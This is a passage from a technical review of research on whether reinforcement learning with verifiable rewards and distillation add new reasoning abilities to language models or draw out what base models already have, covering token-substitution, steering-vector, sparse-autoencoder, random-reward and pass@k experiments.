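When the trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, the base model recovered 90.5% of the gain. One opening word recovered 35% of the gain. (Every answer in the fourth row also began with "Alright".) In a sample of successful answers, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and forcing "Wait" into the text hurt performance, so the benefit depended on making the right choice in context.

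Zhang and colleagues also tried Karan and Du's method, which favours whole answers to which the base model assigns high probability. It added two to four points on MATH500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. The base model's probabilities were not enough to identify the better choices on AIME's harder problems, at least with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

Stronger training changes more tokens. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team inserted tokens from two RLVR-trained models into answers by their common base model, Qwen2.5-32B. On AIME 2024, changing about 38 tokens per answer raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, matching the weaker trained model. Matching the stronger model, DAPO-32B, which scored 44%, took about 280. Accuracy rose gradually as the team allowed more insertions. Inserting about 29 base-model tokens into the weaker trained model's answers lowered its accuracy to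 8%. SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions than RLVR did.

### A cheaper way to make the change

If RLVR mostly changes a few uncertain choices, a simpler method might do the same. Akgül and colleagues built one called ReasonMaxxer. They sampled 20 answers to each of 150 problems and kept 50 that the base model solved only some of the time. They then trained a LoRA correction to make uncertain tokens more likely in right answers and less likely in wrong ones, while keeping the model close to its original behaviour elsewhere.

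ReasonMaxxer cost between $4 and $25 per model. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.2% across six benchmarks with ReasonMaxxer, while two versions trained with full reinforcement learning averaged 41.0% and 48.5%. The ReasonMaxxer team estimates that the better of those two cost $6,300 to train.

ReasonMaxxer keeps much of RLVR, although Akgül and colleagues describe it as free of reinforcement learning. It checks the model's own answers and gives each one an advantage using nearly the same formula as GRPO, but it doesn't keep sampling new answers as the model improves. Training only on the right answers gave about half the gain, so the wrong ones mattered too.

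The rival models' poor scores in these tests also weaken the comparison. ORZ-32B scored 6.7% on AIME 2024, whereas Hu, Lu and colleagues measured 41.9% when they compared it with their model distilled from R1. A different prompt or length limit could account for the gap. ReasonMaxxer brought the same base model to 11.7%. The result shows that cheap training can match RLVR under conditions where RLVR gains little, but not that it can produce a model like DAPO-32B.

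### One problem, or random rewards

RLVR can also work with very little data. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reported large improvements from a single problem. One problem can be enough because the model writes new answers to it at every training step, and the rewards can still favour some ways of working over others. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. Since a mathematics problem can't teach chemistry, the model must have known the chemistry already.

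Rewards that ignore a model's answers can still improve its score. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after Alibaba released the model.

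That pattern raised the suspicion that Qwen had seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Alibaba acknowledges possible contamination in its own report on Qwen2.5-Math. This matters because much of the evidence for small updates comes from Qwen models and older benchmarks. Morris and colleagues mention contamination as a possible reason Qwen needs so few trained numbers.

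Another proposed explanation is the limit that GRPO places on each update. If the limit lets a token's probability grow by at most a fifth, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 never reaches the limit because no probability can exceed 1. Random rewards might therefore push a model towards whatever it already favours. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that this effect is too small, and that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

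Contamination can't be the whole explanation either. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw large gains in OLMo 2 on newly generated arithmetic problems. They also took one checkpoint from just before the start of mid-training and one from just after, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. Since both were trained on the same answers and rewards, the difference must lie in the models.

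In one experiment, Mao and colleagues also removed the mathematics. They kept the instruction to solve a maths problem but replaced the question with random tokens and rewarded answers at random. The best of 32 runs raised a mid-training checkpoint's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The best run overstates the typical gain, but this training contained neither problems nor correct answers. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce correct answers more reliably.

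### Small changes in a long trace

These results support the part of the inference that says the trained models must rely largely on what their weights already held. A method for solving word problems almost certainly doesn't fit into 208 bits, and random rewards contain no mathematics. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports this, finding that RLVR changed what models wrote but did not reshape how they internally represent arithmetic errors.

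A small update can add only a little information, but it can make the model do much more computation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, changing 4% of the tokens nearly doubled the length of the answers, from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200. Each extra token requires another pass through the same layers, and the base model rarely wrote answers that long.

Small differences in token choice also compound over a long solution. Four per cent of 6,200 tokens is about 250. If the base model had a 50% chance of picking the trained model's token at each of those points, its chance of matching all 250 would be about 5 in $10^{76}$. Its chance of solving the problem is far higher, because many other routes lead to a correct answer. But the base model might never write a particular long solution, even if it ranks every token in that solution among its top five. We therefore can't tell from the token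 counts whether RLVR makes new solutions possible.

A small update can still be hard to find. An eight-digit code holds only 27 bits, but guessing it could take 100 million attempts. Zhu and colleagues rely on this difference when they search with a teacher model that has many trainable weights and then compress the result. An update of thirteen numbers may likewise come from a long search through the model's own answers.

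Steering vectors, which change no weights at all, offer a more direct test of what a base model already contains.

### What an untuned score can hide

The same training does little for a model that has had too little pre-training. Mao and colleagues trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint that had seen only 34 billion tokens, and 500 steps with correct rewards improved its arithmetic by 0.4 points on average. A checkpoint from the end of pre-training, after 3.9 trillion tokens, started at 2.5%, but the same 500 steps raised its score to between 61.5% and 90.5%.

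The scores before training did little to predict this. Two other checkpoints both scored 3.5% on arithmetic before training. After training with correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%. When a few hundred training steps, or a few dollars' worth of computing, can make that much difference, an untuned model's score is more like a lower limit on what its users could get from it.

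## Whether the reasoning mechanisms are already in the base model

The small updates in the last section changed what models wrote, but they don't establish whether the models gained new reasoning procedures. A base model might already be able to check a result or return to an earlier step, but rarely do so. Researchers test this by changing a base model's internal state while it writes, with its weights frozen. If such a change makes the model reason well, the model probably had the procedures already.

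### Activations and steering vectors

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its result to it. A model with 1.5 billion weights might have 1,536 activations per token, which researchers treat as a point in 1,536-dimensional space. Some directions in that space correspond to recognisable features of the text.

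To find a direction for backtracking, researchers can average the activations $h$ at positions where a model is about to backtrack and subtract the average over all positions:

$$v = \operatorname{mean}(h \mid \text{about to backtrack}) - \operatorname{mean}(h)$$

The result is a steering vector $v$. While the model writes, software replaces $h$ with $h + cv$, where $c$ sets the strength. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) tried this on two models distilled from R1. Adding the vectors made the models backtrack, express uncertainty and test examples more often, and subtracting them had the opposite effect. So these distilled models have directions that affect reasoning behaviors, but the experiment doesn't show whether the directions existed before distillation.

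### A direction that only the distilled model acts on

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the backtracking direction in a base model. They had GPT-4o mark where reasoning traces backtracked, then ran the traces through base Llama-3.1-8B and computed a vector from its activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. That window usually falls at the start of the previous sentence, before any "Wait" appears.

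Adding this vector to the version of Llama distilled from R1 made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model did not. A vector computed from the distilled model's own activations produced the same pattern, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Identical directions score 1, and two random directions in a space this large would score close to 0.

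Ward and colleagues use "repurposed" in the title because they think the base model already represents some concept that tends to come before backtracking, and that only the distilled model has learned to backtrack in response. On this view, training added the connection, much as a mechanic might connect a car's existing fuel gauge to a new warning light.

Nobody knows what concept the vector represents. Ward and colleagues tested whether it was uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive. The vector doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait", so it does more than promote that word. It is also present throughout ordinary text, sometimes with no backtracking nearby, and the distilled model sometimes backtracks without it, so it is probably one of several signals involved in backtracking. Ward and colleagues studied only one pair of models, and they measured backtracking by counting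 only two words, which would miss a base model that wrote "Actually, that's wrong".

### Vectors trained with rewards

Averaging is a crude way to find a useful direction. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) instead used RLVR to train one vector per layer, leaving all the original weights frozen, in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. The same vectors apply to every token of every problem. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers, so its vectors contain 43,008 trained numbers in total. In the results below, each model was trained on problems from the same benchmark it was tested on.

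| Model | Benchmark | Untrained | Vectors trained | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
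| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The vectors came within two points of full training for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, beat it once, and fell five to seven points short in the other five cases.

The scores near zero are weak evidence about mathematical ability, because the checker accepted an answer only inside a particular LaTeX box, which base models rarely write. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) used a different prompt and grader, and measured the base Qwen2.5-1.5B at 51.9% on GSM8K and the base Llama-3.1-8B at 32.3% on MATH500. The Llama figure is higher than the 27.4% that Sinii and colleagues got after training every weight. The Instruct model's gains are better evidence, because it started from reasonable scores.

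Sinii and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the skills. They acknowledge that this assumes a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. This assumption is plausible for a single fixed direction, but the later layers process whatever the vector adds, and 43,008 trained numbers can hold far more information than the 13 that Morris and colleagues trained.

A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), examined what such vectors do. Vectors at every layer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks to 42.9%, and full training raised it to 43.8%. Without either, the model scored 14.3% when it sampled its tokens at random and 24.8% when it always took the most probable one. Always taking the most probable token was therefore enough for about a third of the gain.

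Training a single vector at the last layer closed about half the gap. No layers come after it, so the vector can only make certain tokens more or less likely. It mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Starting the untrained model's answer with "To", without the vector, gave about 75% of the vector's improvement. Vectors at middle layers worked better, reaching about 40%, and their effects are harder to trace to particular words.

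The vectors also worked in related models, though unevenly. Vectors trained on base Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the Instruct version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Among the 7-billion-weight models, vectors from the mathematics version made the Instruct version worse. Where the vectors do transfer, the later training that separates the two models must have preserved the useful directions.

### Sorting a trace into kinds of step

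A single always-on vector can't show which procedures a model has or when it uses them. To study these separately, researchers first need a list of the kinds of step in a trace. Venhoff and colleagues built theirs with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few parts. For an activation $x$, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \operatorname{TopK}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{enc}})\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

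and training reduces the squared distance between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the others to zero, so the network has to describe each activation with at most $k$ features.

Venhoff and colleagues averaged the activations over each sentence, then used sparse autoencoders with between 5 and 50 features and $k = 3$. Most sparse autoencoders for language models have thousands of features. With so few, each feature comes to represent a broad type of sentence. They then used a language model to name each feature from example sentences. The 15 categories for the distilled Llama included "Planning Next Steps", "Numeric Calculation Steps" and "Verifying Intermediate Steps", which covered sentences such as "Wait, but hold on, is that correct?"

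Ten to twenty categories were enough to cover the traces well, and the team's final lists had 5 to 15. The features were also stable. When the team retrained one autoencoder five times from different random starts, 93% of its features matched between runs, compared with about 30% for large autoencoders in earlier research.

A category of features can be stable and still reflect wording rather than reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that were much more active on reasoning traces than on ordinary web text. They inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45–90% of the supposed reasoning features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For 248 of the rest, a language model searched for counterexamples, such as paraphrases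 that kept the reasoning but no longer activated the feature. None of the 248 qualified as a reasoning feature.

That test is strict. The search could go through ten rounds and needed only three counterexamples of each kind, so a feature that usually tracks reasoning could still fail. Ma and colleagues also studied single features from large autoencoders, so their result doesn't carry over directly to a few sentence categories. It does mean that a label such as "verifying" is weak evidence of verification. The better test is whether steering with the category improves a model's answers.

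### A reasoning model that steers a base model

Venhoff and colleagues ran that test, and their conclusion changed between the paper's first version, in October 2025, and its 2026 ICML version. In both versions, a base model writes the answer while a reasoning model processes the same text. The autoencoder identifies the kind of reasoning step from the reasoning model's activations, and software adds the matching steering vector to the base model. They call the combination a hybrid model, but it is unrelated to hybrid architectures such as Olmo Hybrid.

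In the October version, the best steered base model recovered 91% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model, with steering on 12% of tokens. The title states the conclusion: base models know how to reason, and reasoning models learn when. Results on GSM8K varied widely, however. These are the scores for the three smaller pairs with a limited search over steering strengths:

| Base model | Base | Steered | Distilled from R1 | Gap recovered |
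|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 83.8% | 75.4% | 80.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8% | 54.6% | 83.4% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.8% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 0% |

The first pair had no gap to recover, because the distilled model scored lower than its base. The gap for Qwen2.5-14B was only 3.4 points, so a one-point change in the steered score would change the recovery figure by 29 percentage points. The main results for these models came from a wider search over ten strengths and five token ranges. Venhoff and colleagues say smaller models often gained little without extensive tuning.

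### Different results for RLVR and distillation

The 2026 version has nine pairs of base and reasoning models and trains the steering vectors in a new way. The team ran reasoning traces through the base model and found the positions where the two models would choose different next tokens. They trained one vector per category to make the base model more likely to choose the reasoning model's token at those positions. A small network, trained at the same time, sets the vectors' strength. When the steered model answers a question, a vector is applied only where the two models' token choices differ.

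Four of the reasoning models, the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models, were trained with RLVR and no SFT on traces. Four others were distilled from R1. QwQ-32B was trained with SFT on traces and then reinforcement learning. The last column averages the gap recovered on GSM8K, MATH500 and a separate set of 1,000 competition problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base, MATH500 | Steered, MATH500 | Reasoning model, MATH500 | Average gap recovered |
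|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | RLVR | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B | RLVR | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 81% |
| ORZ-7B | RLVR | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 62% |
| ORZ-32B | RLVR | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 68% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | −2% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | −3% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 19% |
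| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 20% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 20% |

Steering recovered about 76% of the gap for the RLVR-trained models, averaged over three benchmarks, and 11% for the distilled ones. The 11% matches the average for GSM8K and MATH500 alone. Including the third benchmark lowers the average for the distilled models to about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues now conclude that RLVR mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms its base model already has, while distillation adds new ones.

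The October version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* tested no RLVR-only models. It used the same four distilled models and QwQ-32B, so the claim in the title originally came from the five models for which the revised method recovers least. The evidence for it now comes from the four ORZ models. Counting QwQ-32B as RL-trained, as an earlier abstract did, would lower the RLVR average from 76% to 65%.

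The percentages from the two versions aren't comparable because the models' underlying scores changed. The three smaller distilled reasoning models scored 11 to 15 points higher on MATH500 in the second version. On GSM8K, base Qwen2.5-14B fell from 90.8% to 77.3%, and its gap to the reasoning model widened from 3.4 points to about 20. The steered Llama recovered 37% of its gap in the first version and none in the second. The second result agrees with Ward and colleagues' failure to make the same base model backtrack.

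### What the reasoning model supplies

Unlike an ordinary base model, a steered base model has a reasoning model checking every token of its answer. A token goes unsteered when the two models agree on it, so the low share of steered tokens understates how closely the reasoning model checks the answer.

Steering could pass on enough information to specify a correct answer, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that it uses too few tokens and vectors to do so. If the software steers 120 tokens in a 1,000-token answer, choosing among 15 categories each time, those choices could carry up to 469 bits. Specifying a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10 bits. The steering signal is also new for each problem and comes from a model that can often solve it. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained hold fewer bits and stay the same for every problem, so they can't contain the answer to a particular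 question.

In practice, the signal is a poor way to send an answer. A vector for numeric calculation may prompt the base model to calculate, but the base model still has to produce the number. Outside information is more likely to enter through the vectors themselves, because the team trained them on the reasoning model's token choices. For a 1.5-billion-weight model, the 15 vectors contain 23,040 trained numbers, which could give the base model some of the reasoning model's wording and layout along with any real procedure.

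In control experiments on ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Steering at the right times but with a randomly chosen category recovered 20–28%. With random directions in place of the trained vectors, the base models did worse than with no steering. Steering at random positions failed for the smaller model but recovered 28% for the larger one. The choice of category matters, although some of the benefit seems to come from steering with almost any trained vector.

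All of these controls still use the reasoning model to determine what kind of step should come next. A cleaner test would choose the categories with a classifier given only the base model's activations. If the classifier did this nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model would need much less outside help than it gets in these experiments.

Some of the recovered gap may also be due to format. Venhoff and colleagues measured base Qwen2.5-7B at 71.5% on GSM8K, and steering raised it to 90.7%. Zeng and colleagues had measured the same base model at 88.2%. If Zeng's prompt drew out more of what the model could already do, steering added only 2.5 points to that ability.

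### Weak vectors or missing mechanisms

Low recovery for distilled models could mean that the base model lacks the mechanisms or that the vectors failed to activate them. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Their results show that weak vectors must be part of the explanation. Three of the nine pairs share the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 95.5% on GSM8K with vectors and timing from ORZ-32B but 78.4% with those from R1-Distill-32B. The distilled model itself scored 97.6%.

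The base model evidently had what it needed to solve nearly all of these problems, so the low recovery with R1-Distill-32B can't show that the base model lacked the ability. The distilled model may solve them differently, using steps that are hard to induce in the base model. One can defensibly say that distillation installs new mechanisms, if that means new ways of solving problems, but these results don't establish that the new ways were necessary.

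Style could also explain some of the difference. A distilled model is trained on another model's text, so many of its differences from its base model may be in phrasing. The software steered 12–24% of tokens for the distilled pairs and 5–12% for the ORZ pairs. A vector that has to reproduce R1's phrasing as well as its reasoning is harder to fit, and the vectors for distilled models did fit their training targets less well.

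*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) provides separate evidence that distillation changes how a model works. It traced which attention heads, the units that look up earlier tokens, contribute to answers on competition problems. About two-thirds of the heads that mattered before distillation still did afterwards, and a substantial number of others became active. Switching off selected newly active heads affected performance, though not every one was important for reasoning. These heads were already in the base model, so they could have had other uses before distillation, like the direction that Ward and colleagues found.

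R1 learned largely through reinforcement learning, starting from a base model with 671 billion weights. If RLVR mostly draws on what a base model already has, the mechanisms that are new to a distilled model may be procedures that R1's much larger base already had, passed on through R1's traces. This would fit the higher recovery for the 14- and 32-billion-weight distilled models, whose own bases may already have had more of those procedures.

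For the two larger RLVR-trained models, steering recovered less of the gap on harder problems. With ORZ-32B, it recovered 94% on GSM8K, 60% on MATH500 and 49% on the separate competition set. For the two smaller models, it recovered more of the gap on harder problems, and with ORZ-0.5B the steered base model scored slightly higher than the reasoning model on the competition set. The remaining gap for the larger models could come from ability that RLVR added, or from ability the base model already had but that a few fixed steering directions can't bring out.

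## Whether trained models solve problems their base models cannot

Steering can fail because the vectors are too weak, so a poor result doesn't prove that a base model lacks an ability. Another test is to let the base model attempt each problem many times. If it never solves the problems that the trained model does, training has probably extended the range of problems the model can solve. If it sometimes solves them, training may only have made the model succeed more often.

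### How two pass@k curves cross

Researchers usually plot pass@k for both models as $k$ grows. Suppose half the problems on a test are easy and half are hard, and a base model solves each easy problem in 40% of attempts and each hard one in 2%. After RLVR, the figures are 90% and 0.2%.

| Attempts per problem ($k$) | Base model, pass@k | RLVR model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 47.4% | 50.4% |
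| 16 | 63.8% | 51.6% |
| 128 | 96.2% | 61.3% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 93.6% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

The trained model's success rate on the first attempt is more than twice the base model's, but the base model overtakes it at $k = 5$. Rare successes on hard problems barely affect pass@1 but have a larger effect on pass@$k$ when $k$ is large.

The result depends heavily on the number of attempts, $k$. The base model leads by 35 points at 128 attempts and by 6 at 1,024, but has no lead at 10,000. A model gives almost every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve everything. "Cannot solve" therefore has to mean "did not solve in this many attempts". Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, calculate that if a model fails all 256 attempts, we can be 95% confident only that its chance of success per attempt is below about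 1.2%.

Lucky guesses are another difficulty. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get about 64% of the problems right at least once in $k = 1{,}024$ attempts. Lucky guesses are less of a problem in programming, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests.

Formatting errors mostly distort results at small $k$. If a base model gets a problem right in 30% of attempts but formats only half of those answers correctly, its pass@1 falls to 15%, while its pass@128 stays close to 100%. The errors therefore exaggerate the trained model's lead at $k = 1$. They lower the base model's score at large $k$ only if it almost never produces an answer that the checker accepts.

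### Base models overtake RLVR models

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models with versions trained by RLVR on six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem ($k = 1$), but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images gave similar results, although the starting models in those tests had usually already been trained to follow instructions.

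The two models also solved mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved 19 of those.

On a test set of 821 competition problems, more training widened the base model's lead at pass@256. The base model scored 69.1%, while the trained model scored 68.3% after 150 steps of GRPO and 63.9% after 450, although its pass@1 kept rising. The MATH500 results are less clear. The trained model was slightly ahead of the base model after 150 steps (97.2% against 96.2%) and slightly behind after 450 (95.4%).

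To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning traces behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, they found at least one valid trace for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME, after removing problems that the base model could sometimes guess without a trace, they found valid traces for 5 of the base model's 6 problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and 4 of the trained model's 6. Guessing therefore can't explain much of the base model's success on GSM8K, but six problems are too few to show whether the same is true on AIME.

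Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that all the reasoning paths of the RLVR models already exist in their base models. They rely partly on perplexity, which showed that the trained model's answers were about as predictable to the base model as the more typical of its own. But they measured this on only two problems, and because perplexity is an average over tokens, it mainly shows that the writing is familiar. A solution can consist of likely tokens and still contain an unlikely sequence of decisions.

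### Problems gained and problems lost

The total number of problems a model solves can fall even while it learns to solve new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The model learned to solve a noticeable share of the problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but over time it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

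Part of this movement may be luck. If a model has a 1 in 256 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 256 new attempts 37% of the time. Some problems would therefore appear to become solvable or unsolvable even if training changed nothing.

Kim and colleagues sorted MATH500 problems by how often Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved them in 256 attempts, then tested the model again after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Of the problems the base model had solved 65 to 128 times, 83% were solved more than 128 times after training. Of the 18 it had solved one to four times, three were never solved after training. Kim and colleagues see this as a sign that RLVR sacrifices hard problems, but the base model would probably also have failed to solve two or three of the 18 if they had tested it a second time.

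Their explanation is still plausible. A hard question often gives GRPO no signal, but easier questions in the same batch still change the weights, which may make rare solutions to the hard question even rarer.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or destroy what the base model already contains. That is reasonable for a single problem in isolation, since training can't reward an answer the model never produces. But the model uses the same weights for every problem, so practice on problems it sometimes solves could also help it solve one it never has.

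Another of Kim and colleagues' experiments suggests that RLVR improves the quality of a model's correct answers. They fine-tuned the base model on its own correct answers to the training problems, and its test accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they used correct answers from the RLVR model instead, it reached 74.2%, about the same as the RLVR model's 74.8%. The RLVR model's answers were not noticeably longer than the base model's, and they used fewer words such as "wait". Kim and colleagues think the base model could not have produced answers of this quality, but the experiment shows only that it seldom did.

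### Longer training and a little help from a teacher

Perhaps the RLVR runs in these studies were too short or too narrow. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained for longer and reported that doing so extends what a model can solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) say in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that it succeeded on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models do badly. Yue and colleagues saw the opposite trend with longer training, but they tested on competition mathematics, which base models know much better. They also found that sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, though the base model still scored higher at large $k$.

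In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to help models with problems that give RLVR no signal. In each of three rounds, they had the model attempt every training problem 256 times. They then picked 20 to 43 problems that it solved rarely or never, had a teacher model write a trace for each, and fine-tuned the model on those traces. Finally, they ran GRPO on problems matched to the model's current ability.

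The traces can help even if they make success only slightly more likely. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers will contain a correct one. If the chance is 5%, about a third will.

Across five models and three benchmarks, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models left 538 problems unsolved in total, and 226 of these became solvable. The number unsolved after training was 350, so about 38 problems must have moved the other way. (The counts don't quite match the benchmark scores. One model's scores imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, whereas the count is 86. But the scores also imply a large fall overall, from about 544 to 371.)

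These gains don't show what RLVR can do alone, because each model also learned from 60 to 103 teacher traces. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model had already been distilled from R1, yet it scored 0% on AIME 2024 and 15.2% on MATH500 at $k = 1$. Venhoff and colleagues measured an older distilled model of the same size at 94.0% on MATH500. A short length limit or a formatting problem could produce such low scores. If so, the models may have solved some of the "new" problems only because they learned to finish their answers or format them properly.

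### New skills made from old ones

Much of the evidence that RLVR teaches new skills comes from artificial tasks, where researchers can control what a model knows beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used functions that change strings of letters. Suppose a model has learned one function that reverses a string and another that doubles every letter. To double the letters in "abc" and then reverse the result, it has to work out "aabbcc" and then "ccbbaa". A model might know both functions and still fail to combine them.

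Yuan and colleagues conclude that models can acquire new skills in reinforcement learning by composing existing ones. Zhang, Neubig and Yue say the trained models handle unseen combinations that the base model could not. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) removed functions from the set because they duplicated others or left most inputs unchanged, so some of the chains may have been easier than their length suggests.

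*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result with fully known pre-training data. Researchers pre-trained a transformer on simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. After this reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved, even with many more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers helped at first, but the gains levelled off, so continuing to sample and reward new answers seems to matter.

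*Composition-RL* (2026) trained larger models on pairs of mathematics problems, joined so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-weight model trained this way reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% after RLVR on separate problems. For a 30-billion-weight model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. These are averages over eight attempts, so they show greater reliability but not whether the base models could have solved the same chains in hundreds of attempts.

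Models apparently need to train on problems that combine skills in order to solve such problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills often exceeded 69% accuracy on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that required both. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills helped much less on combined tasks.

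Rewarding combinations isn't always enough either. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of algebra problems. When SFT had included chains of two, RLVR extended the skill to chains of three to five. When SFT had covered only single problems, RLVR on the longer chains brought no improvement. The paper acknowledges the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The longer chains may have been too hard for a model that had never combined problems, leaving it with too few rewards to learn from.

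Models can learn to combine skills in some arrangements before others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) drew each Countdown solution as a tree of operations. After RLVR, models could use more numbers than in training and build trees of unfamiliar shapes. They learned balanced trees first, such as (a + b) × (c + d), and continued to have trouble with trees that nest to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)).

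### An experiment with known pre-training

Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested these conditions together by training transformers with 100 million weights from scratch. They used artificial word problems about zoos, schools and film festivals. A program generated each problem from a graph of quantities, so the researchers could choose how many arithmetic operations it needed. The program also checked every step of each solution, and an answer counted as correct only if all the steps were right. These controls ruled out lucky guesses and overlap between training and test problems.

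The researchers pre-trained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RLVR improved pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to 100%. On longer problems, training on those with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42% (presumably percentage points, since the base model was near zero on the hardest ones). The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, longer than any in the model's training. Training on problems with 7 to 10 or 17 to 20 operations increased reward only slightly.

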